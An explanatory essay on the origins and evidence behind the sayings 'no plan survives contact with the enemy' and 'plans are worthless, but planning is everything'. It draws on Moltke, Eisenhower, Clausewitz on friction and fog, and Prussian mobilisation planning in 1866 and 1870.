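# Plans Fail on Contact, Planning Remains Indispensable: The Military Maxim and Its Evidence

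## What does the maxim say, and where does it come from?

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" is a military saying about the limits of preparation. It condenses a sentence by Helmuth von Moltke (1800–1891), the field marshal who headed the Prussian General Staff during the wars against Denmark, Austria and France. Dwight D. Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied invasion of western Europe in 1944, popularized a companion saying, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", which he quoted in 1957 as President of the United States. People outside the military now use the two sayings together to advise planning even though the plan will probably fail.

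The advice depends on the difference between a plan and planning. A plan is a statement, made in advance, of who will do what, when, and on what assumptions. Planning is the work of producing one by studying the problem, comparing options, allotting resources and rehearsing. A planning assumption is something unproven that the planners treat as true, such as that a bridge will stand or a neighbouring country will stay neutral, and they should revise the plan if it proves false. In an army, the staff does most of the planning. These officers gather information, work out plans and write orders on behalf of a commander, who makes the decisions.

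Officers also sort plans by scale. The tactical level covers single fights, such as how a battalion takes a hill. The operational level covers a campaign, which is the series of marches, battles and supply arrangements an army uses to pursue a goal in one theatre of war. At the strategic level, governments and high commands decide what the war is for and what resources to commit to it. Plans can fail at one level and hold at another. For example, a battalion may fail to take its hill while the campaign goes on much as its planners intended.

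### Moltke's sentence

Moltke wrote as a staff officer who had spent very little of his life commanding troops. The General Staff he led dated back to 1809, when the reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst set up a section of the Prussian war ministry to draw up plans for mobilisation and training in peacetime and to prepare operations through reconnaissance and the study of terrain (Goertemaker, 2016, *Helmuth von Moltke und das militärische Führungsdenken im 19. Jahrhundert*). When Moltke took charge in October 1857, he had done no regimental duty since 1835. He had seen one large battle, at Nisib in 1839, as adviser to the Ottoman commander Hafiz Pasha, who overrode his advice and suffered a bloody defeat.

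Moltke's essay "On Strategy" dates from 1871, the year the war with France ended. He argued that victory or defeat in battle changes the situation so much that "no human acumen is able to see beyond the first battle", in the translation by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell that the quotation archive WIST reproduces. The commander has to base his next strategic decisions on the new situation, so he cannot make them before the battle. Moltke thought that Napoleon's claim never to have had a plan of operations made sense if understood this way. He then concluded, in the famous sentence, that a plan of operations never "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force". He added that only a layman could see a campaign as the execution of a detailed concept that the commander had held to from beginning to end.

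Moltke believed that much could be planned within that limit. In the same essay, he argued that a staff can and should work out the first assembly of the armies long in advance, because an error there is hard to correct during the whole campaign. Once the armies meet, the result also depends on the opponent's independent will.

In the same vein, CNAS's *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008) gives the essay's definition of strategy as "a system of ad hoc expedients", meaning makeshifts that serve for the moment. Moltke went on to describe strategy as the application of knowledge to practical life and the development of an original idea as circumstances change. Strategy in this sense is more than improvisation, because the commander must already have an idea to develop and knowledge to apply.

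The popular version omits two qualifications, "with any certainty" and "main hostile force". The first limits how far a commander may rely on a plan, but allows that the plan may turn out right well past the first battle. In the short form, every plan fails. Moltke's German is milder still than the English. *Helmuth Moltke citáty*, another quotation collection, gives the phrase as "mit einiger Sicherheit", which is closer to "with reasonable certainty". The second qualification places the limit at the clash with the enemy's principal army, whereas in the short form any contact counts, even with a patrol.

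Some versions also change Moltke's "plan of operations" to "battle plan", which shifts the claim from a campaign to a single battle. His word "strategy" can mislead modern readers in the opposite direction, because nineteenth-century writers used it for much of what officers now call operations. Military Strategy Magazine makes this point about Carl von Clausewitz, the theorist of war who directed the Prussian war academy when Moltke studied there. Moltke's sentence is therefore mostly about what is now called the operational level. Koehler, a German staff officer who wrote a thesis at the Canadian Forces College, goes further, perhaps too far, and credits Moltke's approach to campaign planning with creating that level.

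The essay appeared in German in 1890. O'Toole (2012), in *There's an old saying*, found an English translation of the passage as early as January 1891, in a British service journal's article on cruiser warfare and coast defence. The *Yale Book of Quotations*, which he also cites, dates the German text to 1880, probably an error for 1890. For the short form, *Helmuth Moltke citáty* points to Correlli Barnett's *The Swordbearers*, a 1963 book about the high commanders of the First World War, though earlier examples may well exist.

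The idea is ancient. Curculio's *Great Minds Think Alike* pairs Moltke's line with a passage from the first century in which Seneca already called it an old adage that gladiators make their plan in the ring, while watching the opponent's eyes and hands. Seneca thought people could write down general rules about what fighters usually do and pass them on, even to later generations, but that nobody could advise from a distance on when and how to act.

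### Eisenhower's speech

On 14 November 1957 Eisenhower spoke to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference, a gathering of business executives whom the government was preparing to fill official posts in a national emergency. The American Presidency Project's *Dwight D. Eisenhower* lists the speech under that title and date, and the Eisenhower Library gives the same occasion for its best-known sentence. (The American Battle Monuments Commission, in ABMC's *Remembering World War II*, places it at the National Defense University, which did not yet exist.)

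Eisenhower began with a story, which Chemjobber (2015) quotes at length in *Quote of the day from Ike*. Before the United States entered the First World War, the army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas, set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. A group of reformers thought it silly for American officers to study French terrain, and had the college switch to places where their army might fight, including Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

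Eisenhower said he told the story to illustrate something he had heard long ago in the army: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He reasoned that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned for it. When one comes, he advised, people should first take the old plans off the shelf, "throw them out the window" and start again. But people who have not been planning cannot start to work, or at least not intelligently. The reason to plan, he said, is to stay "steeped in the character of the problem" that one may have to solve. This reasoning goes too far in one respect, because an event can be unexpected in its timing and place but still be of a familiar kind, and then a good part of an old plan may fit. Fire brigades, for example, do not know where the next fire will break out, but they know a great deal about what fires do and plan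 accordingly.

The map story is also an odd illustration of the moral. The maps that the reformers discarded showed the ground where American soldiers soon fought. American troops fought in Alsace again in the autumn and winter of 1944–45, under Eisenhower's supreme command, in a campaign that the US Army later used as a leadership case study in its *Alsace staff ride*. Taken at face value, the story is about reformers who threw out the right preparation because it looked unrealistic, and a listener could fairly conclude that Leavenworth should have kept its maps.

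The story supports the narrower point that sensible people can pick the wrong scenario. The reformers' forecast of where an American army might fight failed within a couple of years. To show that planning is everything, the story would need evidence that officers who had learned to move divisions around Gettysburg did as well in France as officers who had learned on maps of Lorraine, and Eisenhower offered no such comparison. The maps were also not plans. By his account, the college used them for classroom exercises, not to prepare a campaign. He was probably repeating what others had told him, since he graduated from the Leavenworth school only in 1926, according to a biographical account from the Eisenhower Library, roughly a decade after the switch.

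Eisenhower did not claim to have coined the saying. In a 1950 letter to an American diplomat, he credited an unnamed "very successful soldier" with the remark that "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." The letter was found by the website Quote Investigator, whose history of the saying is reprinted in Planet Planning's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020). Both halves of the idea are older. A war correspondent for the London *Daily News* wrote in 1877 that "plans are worthless when the fighting is once begun". In his memoir *A Roving Commission*, which Quote Investigator cites in a 1941 printing, Winston Churchill praised generals who "arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans".

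The 1950 version is the most modest and the easiest to believe. It is about plans that officers draw up in peacetime, perhaps years before a war whose shape they cannot know, and it calls them "of no particular value", which implies they have some. By 1957 the word "peace-time" had gone, "of no particular value" had become "worthless", and "indispensable" had become "everything". Richard Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice-president, changed the line again in his 1962 book *Six Crises*. In his wording, which WIST (2010) records, Eisenhower always found when preparing for battle that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". The remark about peacetime plans had become a claim about combat, based on Eisenhower's own experience. Some officers now credit the line to Moltke.

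Planet Planning, whose writer worked for many years in both city and military planning, calls the saying catchy but inaccurate. He argues that a clear, concise plan that the participants agree on is valuable as a document, and that people without one are improvising. Armed forces, he notes, keep contingency plans on file, test them in exercises with allies and other government departments, and then refine them. His objection has some force even if Moltke was right about prediction, because a plan that forecasts badly may still get a hundred thousand people moving in the same direction on the first morning.

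### Three claims and what would count against them

Eisenhower's sentence and its variants run together three claims of very different strength.

Moltke's sentence makes only a claim about forecasting, that plans predict poorly after contact. A historian can test it by comparing written plans with the records of the campaigns. If most campaigns in a fair sample, chosen without regard to their fame, kept to the planned sequence and timetable well after the first major battle, that would cast serious doubt on the claim. A single such campaign would refute "no plan survives" taken literally, but it wouldn't refute Moltke, who denied only that anyone could count on a plan lasting that long.

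The claim that planning has value even if commanders drop the plan is about causes, which makes it much harder to check. Testing it means comparing forces that planned and then abandoned the plan with similar forces that met the same trouble without having planned. The claim fails if the planners recovered no faster, and planning did harm if they recovered more slowly because they clung to an outdated plan. Such matched pairs are rare in history, and armies that plan carefully also tend to train hard and feed their troops, so a quick recovery may owe little to the planning. Commanders also often discard only part of a plan, and the part they keep may be what saves them.

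The claim that planning is indispensable is bolder still. One clear case of success without planning, in a task of comparable difficulty, would refute it as a universal rule. Defenders could avoid this by counting any thought before action as planning, but then no case could count against the claim, and a commander would learn nothing from it. The claim can be tested if planning means studying, comparing, allotting and rehearsing before the event. Nobody seems to believe literally that planning is "everything", since that would leave no role for the troops, their weapons or luck.

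If planning does help after the plan has gone, something must carry the help across. There are five candidates, all of them hypotheses for the record of actual campaigns to confirm or embarrass:

- Resources in place: planners have depots built, units trained and supplies moved early, and commanders can use these for purposes that nobody wrote down.
- Knowledge of the problem: people who have studied the ground, the enemy and their own limits make sense of fresh news sooner, which was Eisenhower's own explanation.
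- Ready options: a commander who needs a new course can take up an alternative that the staff has already worked through.
- Explicit assumptions: when planners have written down what they are taking for granted, they can recognise the piece of news that ought to make them change course.
- Working relationships: officers and agencies that have planned together know whom to call and how far to trust the answer.

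Of these benefits, depots and written options remain if the whole planning staff leaves, while knowledge of the problem and working relationships go with the people. A commander who inherits a plan from strangers therefore gets only part of what the planning produced. Eisenhower's advice about the window suits knowledge and relationships better than depots, because a depot can't simply be discarded, and one in the wrong place will keep limiting what later planners can do.

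## Why do plans break down in war?

Moltke argued that a plan could extend only as far as the first major battle, because the enemy has a will of his own. Clausewitz gave a longer list of causes in *On War*: friction, unreliable information, danger, physical exertion, chance, and an opponent who reacts. Several of these would disrupt a plan even without enemy action, and the remedies differ. A staff can allow for bad roads by adding a day to the schedule, but this also gives the enemy an extra day to act.

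### Friction

Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, in J. J. Graham's translation, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He illustrated this with a journey that goes wrong without any enemy. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover the last two stages easily, four or five leagues on a high road with post-horses. At the next station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and he is finally glad to reach even miserable lodgings.

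An army faces the same problem as the traveller, multiplied by the number of people in it. Discipline is supposed to make a battalion move as one under a zealous commander, but the battalion is still made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can delay it. Friction occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, so chance can disrupt any part of it. Clausewitz's example of chance is the weather. Rain makes a battalion's three-hour march take eight hours and leaves the cavalry stuck in heavy ground, while fog hides the enemy and keeps a report from reaching the general.

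Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces Clausewitz's first use of the word "friction" to a letter he wrote to his future wife on 29 September 1806, when the Prussian army in the field had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. He used it to describe the resistance that his teacher, Scharnhorst, met from other people's opinions. Less than three weeks later the French beat that army at Jena and Auerstädt. By 1812 Clausewitz had listed eight sources of friction, including the difficulty of keeping an army supplied and the fact that it is never as strong as it looks on paper.

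Danger and exertion make all of this worse. A long march in frost tires soldiers even in peacetime, and Clausewitz noticed that tired, hungry men judge events more gloomily than the facts warrant. The enemy creates danger even without clever tactics. People under fire think less clearly, but staff officers planning in a quiet room may assume that soldiers will think as clearly as they do.

Clausewitz thought that only an army's experience of war could reduce friction, and no general can supply that on demand. He considered peacetime manoeuvres a weak substitute, but far better than drill if they included some of the real difficulties, because a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is already half familiar with it. This is a reason to rehearse an operation even if it never takes place.

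### Twenty steps

A little arithmetic explains why small difficulties add up to large failures. Suppose a plan consists of twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 95 per cent chance. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other more likely to fail. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

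So a plan made entirely of near-certainties fails almost two times in three. Now give the commander enough time and troops to try each step twice. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that the whole plan succeeds is:

0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

Slack is the planners' term for the spare hours, fuel and vehicles that make a second try possible. Doubling up on all twenty steps takes a lot of resources, and a central reserve does nearly as well with fewer. If the commander holds back two units, each able to make up for any one failed step, the plan fails only when three or more steps go wrong, and it succeeds about 92 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to keep some troops without a task, since the commander can expect one step to fail on average but can't tell which.

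Real failures are not independent. For example, the rain that delays the infantry also bogs down the cavalry. If the weather is bad one day in five, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of success on those days and a 98.75 per cent chance on other days, the average is still 95 per cent.

| Chance that the whole plan succeeds | Independent steps | Steps that share the weather |
|---|---|---|
| No slack | 36% | 62% |
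| A second try at every step | 95% | 89% |
| Two reserves, usable for any step | 92% | 84% |

The shared cause helps a plan with no slack, because failures cluster on a few bad days and leave the other days clear. But it makes slack less valuable. The second try takes place in the same rain as the first, and on a bad day four steps fail on average, which is more than two reserves can cover. A planner who assumed that failures were independent would expect second tries to fail one time in twenty, when the true figure is about one in nine. Planners should therefore choose reserves that don't share the original's weakness, such as a railway where the main route is a road that floods.

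The figures in the table are invented, and no staff knows the real figures for its own plan. The table also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but one late column blocks the road for the next. The assumption fails completely against an intelligent enemy, who will look for the step that has no backup and attack it.

### Unreliable information

Clausewitz wrote that much of the information a commander receives in war is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. Frightened people believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it as they pass it on. False reports are more dangerous when they happen to agree than when they contradict each other, because contradictions make an officer stop and check. Each report that agrees adds to the false picture, until he makes a hurried decision that soon proves foolish. Clausewitz told commanders to go by probability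 and, on the whole, to trust their first judgement.

An army's own rumours can mislead it, and its enemy also conceals information. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who worked on the official survey of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, describes how Iraq dispersed its nuclear programme, built decoys and bought parts through front companies after Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Ten years later the US-led coalition set out to destroy the programme from the air. By the last days of the war it had identified fewer than half of the sites, so crews could not aim their accurate laser-guided bombs at the rest.

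Accurate reports can also fail to prompt quick action. Watts takes an example from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. American commanders in Manila heard of the attack on Hawaii nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines. They correctly assumed that Japan's large carriers were all busy at Pearl Harbor, but wrongly assumed that the Zero fighter lacked the range to reach them from Formosa. Because of the second assumption, they did not act quickly on the news.

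Officers now call this kind of uncertainty the "fog of war". Clausewitz never used the phrase or a German equivalent, according to The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse*. He came closest when he wrote that three quarters of the things on which action in war rests lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty, a sentence quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war*. Lighter's *Fog of War* (2007), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives an example of the modern phrase from February 1915, when an American magazine writer credited it to the London newspapers. Older examples may exist.

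Kiesling (2001), a military historian, rejects the division the phrase has encouraged, in which fog is mental and friction is physical. She reads Clausewitz as having one idea, friction, with two forms: the physical difficulty of moving and fighting armies, and the fear, hardship and poor information that hamper a commander. His own words support her reading, since he called the difficulty of seeing things correctly "one of the greatest sources of friction in War".

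### An opponent who reacts

An enemy, unlike bad weather, studies a plan and responds to it. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, bases his reading of *On War* on this point. Clausewitz compared war to a match between two wrestlers, and Beyerchen observes that wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight. A general directs his will at something that reacts, rather than at inert material as a craftsman does, and Clausewitz concluded that "the very nature of interaction is bound to make it unpredictable".

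In what mathematicians call a linear system, a small cause has a small effect, and one can solve a problem in pieces and add up the answers. Beyerchen argues that war, as Clausewitz saw it, is nonlinear because neither is true of it. A beaten army loses heart, disheartened soldiers desert or abandon their weapons, and those losses dishearten the rest. Beyerchen also discusses the old rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, and comments that nobody can work out beforehand which nail in which shoe will matter.

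A computer experiment by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, which Watts recounts, supports the same point. In their simple model of a land battle, each side suffered losses in proportion to the other's strength, and called up reinforcements or withdrew when the numbers crossed set thresholds. The researchers fixed one side, Blue, at 500 troops and varied the other, Red, from 700 to 1,800. More troops did not always help Red, which won some battles with as few as 884 and lost others with as many as 1,623. When the researchers scheduled reinforcements in advance, regardless of how the battle was going, these reversals mostly disappeared. They warned against assuming that real battles behave like their model, but it does at least show that reaction can make an outcome very hard to foresee even without luck or bad intelligence.

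### Did Clausewitz give up on planning?

Many modern soldiers conclude from this that plans matter less as fighting goes on. An article published by the Australian Army Research Centre states almost as a law that order gives way to disorder as opponents interact, and that plans become less relevant. Holmes, in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* (2007), argues that such readers have missed half of the book, because planning is one of its dominant themes and commentators have neglected it in favour of chaos. On his account, Clausewitz's main point about interaction is that a plan must try to predict the enemy's responses and allow for them. Friction makes any plan hard to carry out, and Holmes thinks Clausewitz developed his idea of military genius to address that difficulty, with the genius being above all someone who can get a plan executed.

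Clausewitz's writings give good support for this. His 1812 list of sources of friction includes the tendency to drop a well-considered plan at the sight of the battlefield, which makes sense only if the plan was worth keeping. In Book I he says that an activity becomes more planned the longer it lasts, and that steadfastness draws part of its strength from this. The standard modern English translation, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, omits the direct reference to planning in that sentence, which may be one reason English readers have overlooked the theme.

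Holmes's case is weaker if it means that a plan can specify the enemy's actual reply. Clausewitz's phrase "bound to make it unpredictable" is hard to read as a weaker claim, and his chapter on friction also warns the general not to expect a precision in his results that friction makes impossible. But a staff can judge which replies are likely and prepare for several without knowing which one will come. Beyerchen allows for this when he compares war to a pendulum swinging over three magnets, since an observer can anticipate its general pattern but not its exact path. Holmes seems right about what Clausewitz wanted from a plan, and Beyerchen about how far ahead Clausewitz thought planners could foresee events. A staff that learns only that war is chaotic may not try to work out the enemy's most likely replies, which would be a mistake on either reading.

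### Can better information remove friction?

By the 1990s some American officers expected sensors and computers to let commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts set out to show that friction would persist. He began with the Gulf War, in which the coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft, radar planes that could track vehicles at night, and a much weaker opponent. Low cloud over Baghdad still cancelled or spoiled more than half of the planned stealth-bomber strikes on the second and third nights. On the ground, the US Marines expected to reach Kuwait City within three days, while the armoured corps that were to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard planned on seven to ten. When the Iraqis began to leave early, General Norman Schwarzkopf brought the armoured attack forward by some hours, but the corps never made up the lost time. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know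 where his leading units were, and part of the Guard escaped.

Watts compares this with the German victory over France in 1940, another lopsided campaign in which the winner let a valuable force escape, when some 338,000 Allied troops were evacuated from Dunkirk. He suggests that the gap in friction between winner and loser had hardly changed in fifty years. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he chose the two campaigns for their similarity and admits that nobody has a scale for measuring friction across a whole war.

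His figures on air combat are better. In 112 engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973, 81 per cent of the crews who lost their aircraft noticed the attacker too late to do anything or not at all. From 1981 the Americans ran a large series of simulator tests in which one side had a new radar-guided missile it could fire from beyond visual range. The missile improved that side's overall score, but who won an engagement still depended most on awareness of where everyone was and what they were doing.

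Better information then helped a great deal. Watts reports on fighters with a new data link, which showed each pilot the friendly and hostile aircraft around him and which targets his companions had chosen. They won by four to one or better against fighters of the type that had done so well in the Gulf. He concludes that technology can shift the balance of friction in favour of the side that has it. Once both sides have the same equipment, he expects the advantage to return to whoever absorbs and acts on the information faster, and friction to appear in new places.

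That last prediction rests much more on general arguments about human limits, scattered knowledge and nonlinear systems than on data. Watts also defines friction broadly enough to include political limits on force and mismatches between ends and means, which no sensor could eliminate. His claim that friction will not vanish is therefore easy to defend. It is less clear whether better information can greatly reduce friction for both sides at once.

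The war in Ukraine is a harder case than Iraq in 1991, since both armies watch the front with drones and neither is helpless. Van der Hoeven (2024), a columnist for the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, recalls the hope at the start of the century that the information revolution would lift the fog of war, and remarks that disinformation has grown along with information. That is an opinion, and a proper test would count how often each side still surprised the other as drones multiplied, and check whether the side that saw more also carried out more of its plans.

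## What did the Prussian General Staff fix in advance in 1866 and 1870, and what did it leave open?

Until the first battle, an army travels mostly through its own country, on its own railways, and the enemy can do little to stop it. The Prussian General Staff planned that stage to the hour, and the rest of the campaign only in outline. Moltke wrote in *The Franco-German War of 1870—71* that "the advance to the frontier was alone pre-arranged in every detail". He left the measures for beating the French to be chosen on the spot.

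### The staff in peacetime

A Prussian general had two groups of assistants. One handled administration and discipline, and the other, the general staff, handled everything that bore directly on the fighting. Wilkinson explained this division to British readers in *The Brain of an Army* (1895). General staff officers moved between working under Moltke in Berlin and serving with the armies and corps. The officer who received an order in the field had usually had the same training as the officer who wrote it.

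They learned it largely by solving problems. In a map exercise, an officer received a situation on paper and wrote the orders he would give. On a staff ride, a senior officer led a group across real country, set them a problem at each halt and criticised their answers. Officers thus learned to draw similar conclusions from the same news even when they could not consult each other. *The Operational Leadership of Helmuth von Moltke* (Ohls, 1994) lists the staff's other peacetime duties, including collecting information on foreign armies, revising war plans and running mobilisation exercises. In an 1890 letter that Wilkinson printed, Moltke warned that nobody could improvise a general staff when war broke out. He said it had to work closely with the troops beforehand and needed the confidence of its future commander.

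Mobilisation means calling up reservists, equipping them and bringing units to war strength. Deployment moves those units to their starting positions for the campaign. The staff and the War Ministry revised the mobilisation tables every year. For the war of 1870, they also drew up a travel table for each body of troops, listing its starting point, day and hour of departure, journey length, food stops and arrival station. They assigned billets near those stations and stocked magazines. Moltke wrote that only the King's signature was then missing.

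Moltke planned deployment closely because an army can hardly repair a mistake in its first assembly, and railways strengthened this reason. A train could carry men across Prussia in a day or two, but once a corps had unloaded its horses, guns and wagons, it moved at perhaps fifteen miles a day. Shifting it to another line required trains that were already carrying other troops. The choice of stations therefore settled where each corps could fight for the first weeks of the war.

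### 1866: five railways

Moltke revised his deployment against Austria for six years before settling it. Wilkinson's *Moltke's Projects for the Campaign of 1866 Against Austria* goes one by one through more than twenty of his memoranda on the deployment, which the General Staff published in 1896. In 1860 Moltke expected the Austrians to march on Berlin. He planned to meet them from the river Elbe with his main army and leave a single corps in Silesia, Prussia's south-eastern province. By 20 April 1866 he had five corps in Silesia and only two in Lusatia, farther west. He now thought the Austrians were most likely to attack Silesia, and he had noticed that an attack from there would drive them away from their supply lines.

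He argued for speed because he expected Prussia to assemble its army faster than Austria. On 2 April he calculated that Prussia, with five railways, could have its army on the frontier in 25 days, while Austria needed 45 days to collect 200,000 men. The next day he sent the war minister, Albrecht von Roon, a forecast that assumed both sides began to mobilise together. On the eighteenth day Prussia would have 143,000 men against 117,000, and on the twenty-fifth about 285,000 against 159,000. By the forty-second day another 80,000 Austrians would have arrived, cutting the Prussian lead from 126,000 men to about 50,000. Each day that Austria armed and Prussia did not would shorten the period of Prussian advantage by a day.

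The letter frightened King William. Roon asked Moltke to write something more reassuring, and Moltke replied that he wanted only to make the King's decision easier by describing the situation truthfully. The King did not order mobilisation until May. On 2 May Moltke calculated that if the King delayed the order until the tenth, Prussia could no longer assemble a force in Silesia equal to the Austrian one, and would have to give up the advantages of attacking from there.

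The deployment went almost perfectly, and a rumour spread that Moltke had spent the mobilisation on his sofa, reading a book. According to *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley, 2022), Prussian trains carried 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the assembly areas in 21 days, from 16 May to 5 June, or about 9,400 men a day. If the five lines shared the load equally, a single line would have taken 105 days.

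The five rail lines ended in different places, and Prussian forces stood along an arc of more than 300 miles, including an army in the west that faced Austria's German allies. Moltke could have united the main armies inside Prussia, but that would have used up the days he had gained, so he decided to unite them in enemy territory.

### Into Bohemia

Three Prussian armies were to invade Bohemia, the Austrian province south of the mountains. The Army of the Elbe, with 48,000 men, and the First Army, with 93,000 under Prince Frederick Charles, were in the west. The Second Army, with 115,000 under the Crown Prince of Prussia, was in Silesia. On 22 June Moltke, still in Berlin, ordered all three to cross the mountains and meet near Gitschin. The main Austrian army under Ludwig von Benedek was approaching the same area from Olmütz, to the south-east.

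Soldiers call the danger Moltke ran "defeat in detail", which means that an enemy beats one part of an army before the other arrives. The attrition rule from the RAND experiment gives a rough idea of its size. Under that rule, if both sides fight equally well, a force counts as the square of its numbers. Suppose Benedek has 240,000 men, close to Moltke's forecast for the forty-second day. Against all 256,000 Prussians at once, he loses. But if he catches the 141,000 in the west first and the 115,000 in the east afterwards, and fights each to the finish, his surviving strength in thousands is:

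√(240² − 141² − 115²) ≈ 157

Prussia would then have no army left in Bohemia. Real armies retreat long before they are destroyed, and the Prussian infantry's rifle fired much faster than the Austrian one. Benedek also had little time, since the two Prussian wings were less than a hundred miles apart. Still, the calculation shows why many soldiers thought the plan reckless.

On 27 June, after reading the day's telegrams, Moltke concluded that the Austrians were neither bold enough nor concentrated enough to try it. The Austrians briefly checked part of the Second Army at Trautenau, but the Prussians won most of the other fights that week and the two wings drew closer. Moltke had gone five days without knowing whether his gamble would work. He was right about Benedek, but he could not have predicted Benedek's behavior from the railway tables.

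Then the Prussians lost track of the main Austrian army because, as Ohls points out, they used their cavalry badly. Late on 2 July Frederick Charles discovered a large force near the fortress of Königgrätz. He ordered an attack for the next morning and asked the Crown Prince to strike the Austrian flank. The staff woke Moltke with his report shortly before midnight. Moltke saw a chance to destroy Benedek's whole army, but feared that the Crown Prince would send too little help. Moltke sent the Crown Prince an order, countersigned by the King, to march at once with everything he had. The Crown Prince's headquarters had told Frederick Charles that it could spare only one corps, but it changed its mind when Moltke's order arrived at four in the morning.

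The First Army and the Army of the Elbe fought alone through the morning of 3 July, and the battle was still undecided when the Crown Prince's first troops arrived at about eleven. His attack on the Austrian right won it. On the other flank, the Army of the Elbe failed to complete the encirclement, and most of Benedek's army escaped. Austria soon agreed to an armistice.

Nobody had planned a battle at Königgrätz on 3 July, or the hurried march that decided it, but peacetime work helped. The earlier deployment had put the Second Army where it could reach the Austrian flank in a morning, and its staff got the whole army marching on a four o'clock order. The Prussian chain of command was also shorter. Moltke wrote brief directives to four army commanders and left the method to them, while Benedek's headquarters wrote detailed orders for at least thirteen subordinates. Officers later developed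 Moltke's approach into *Auftragstaktik*.

Commanders did not always cooperate under this system. In western Germany, General Vogel von Falckenstein turned away from his task of defeating the Hanoverian army, partly because Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, had interfered. Moltke had to send extra troops and order him back.

### Equal numbers on the field

Wilkinson thought Königgrätz a mere "make-shift", the best Moltke could do for a government that had hesitated until its best opportunity had passed. The two sides were about equal on the field, but he argued that the same attack would have met a heavily outnumbered Austrian army if the King had acted in early April. Wilkinson admired Moltke and could not test this, but his point about numbers undermines the usual account that Prussia won because its railway plan put more men into the field sooner. That lead had gone by the day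 of the decisive battle, so something other than numbers must explain the victory. The railways still mattered, since without them Prussia might have been outnumbered after starting so late.

Much of Prussia's lead in concentrating its forces also came from its railway network, which planning helped it exploit. Ohls credits Prussia with five railways for the concentration, while Benedek's supplies depended on one. Even with a staff as good as Moltke's, Austria would still have needed extra weeks to bring its army north.

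The staff planned supply far less well than transport. Kelley, a US Army officer, notes that the official Prussian history describes the use of trains in the deployment but not during the weeks of fighting. Many Prussian officers thought supply was clerks' work. Martin van Creveld, one of the historians Kelley draws on, argued in *Supplying War* that railways did much less for the Prussian armies once they had marched off than is popularly believed.

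Kelley compares this with General William Sherman's advance on Atlanta in 1864, during the American Civil War. Sherman depended on one vulnerable railway and assumed that the enemy would cut it. His staff stockpiled rails, sleepers and bridge parts at Chattanooga, kept loaded repair trains waiting, and stationed a division of infantry to guard the work crews. Confederate raiders interrupted traffic on 20 of the campaign's 120 days, but never for more than four days at a time.

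Sherman's staff could not know which bridge the enemy would burn, but it could have timber ready for any of them. A staff can therefore usefully prepare more than Moltke's division between the first deployment and everything afterwards suggests, because it can stock what it needs to recover from failures whose time and place it cannot predict. Prussia got away with neglecting this in 1866, at least in part because the war lasted only seven weeks.

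### 1870: two mobilisations

Four years later, Prussia and France began to mobilise almost together. France called up its reserves on 15 July 1870, and King William signed the Prussian order on the night of the 16th. When he reached Mainz a fortnight later, 300,000 men were on or beyond the Rhine. The full first wave of 384,000 consisted of the First Army under Karl von Steinmetz, with 60,000 men, the Second under Frederick Charles, with 194,000 including its reserve, and the Third under the Crown Prince, with 130,000. Another 100,000 had to wait three weeks for room on the railways.

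The South German chiefs of staff had also agreed with Berlin beforehand that Prussia would not send troops to guard particular places, such as the Black Forest. They accepted Moltke's argument that a large army on the middle Rhine, ready to march into Alsace, would protect southern Germany better. This plan seemed to leave their own territory undefended, and it is hard to imagine four governments agreeing to it in the week war broke out.

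France planned to send its main army across the Rhine near Strasbourg to separate the South Germans from the North Germans, while the fleet landed troops on the Prussian coast. This required the main army to assemble in Alsace, but the railways could take only 100,000 men to Strasbourg. Another 150,000 had to get off at Metz, on the other side of the Vosges mountains.

Moltke describes what followed with some relish. Regiments left for the frontier before their reservists and equipment arrived. The reservists then piled up at depots, where staff often didn't know where the regiments had gone. Corps lacked wagons, hospitals and administrators. Staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. When Napoleon III reached Metz, eight days after declaring war, he ordered an advance, but his marshals told him the army was not able to. France soon gave up both the invasion and the landing.

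Some French officers had seen the problem. Marshal Niel set up a commission on military railways in July 1869, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, but he died a month later. His successor, Edmond Leboeuf, dissolved the commission and left a needed line from Verdun to Metz unfinished. Niel had also tried and failed to get French officers to attend lectures, as Prussian officers did in every garrison.

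France had a plan but had not done the planning, as this report uses those terms. The two mobilisations are the closest this period offers to a matched pair, since the neighbouring countries started a day apart. The comparison is still imperfect, because Prussia had more trained reservists and had fully mobilised only four years earlier, and the main source here is the winning general. But mobilisation tables exist to prevent reservists from being unable to find their regiments, so it seems fair to credit the planning with much of the difference.

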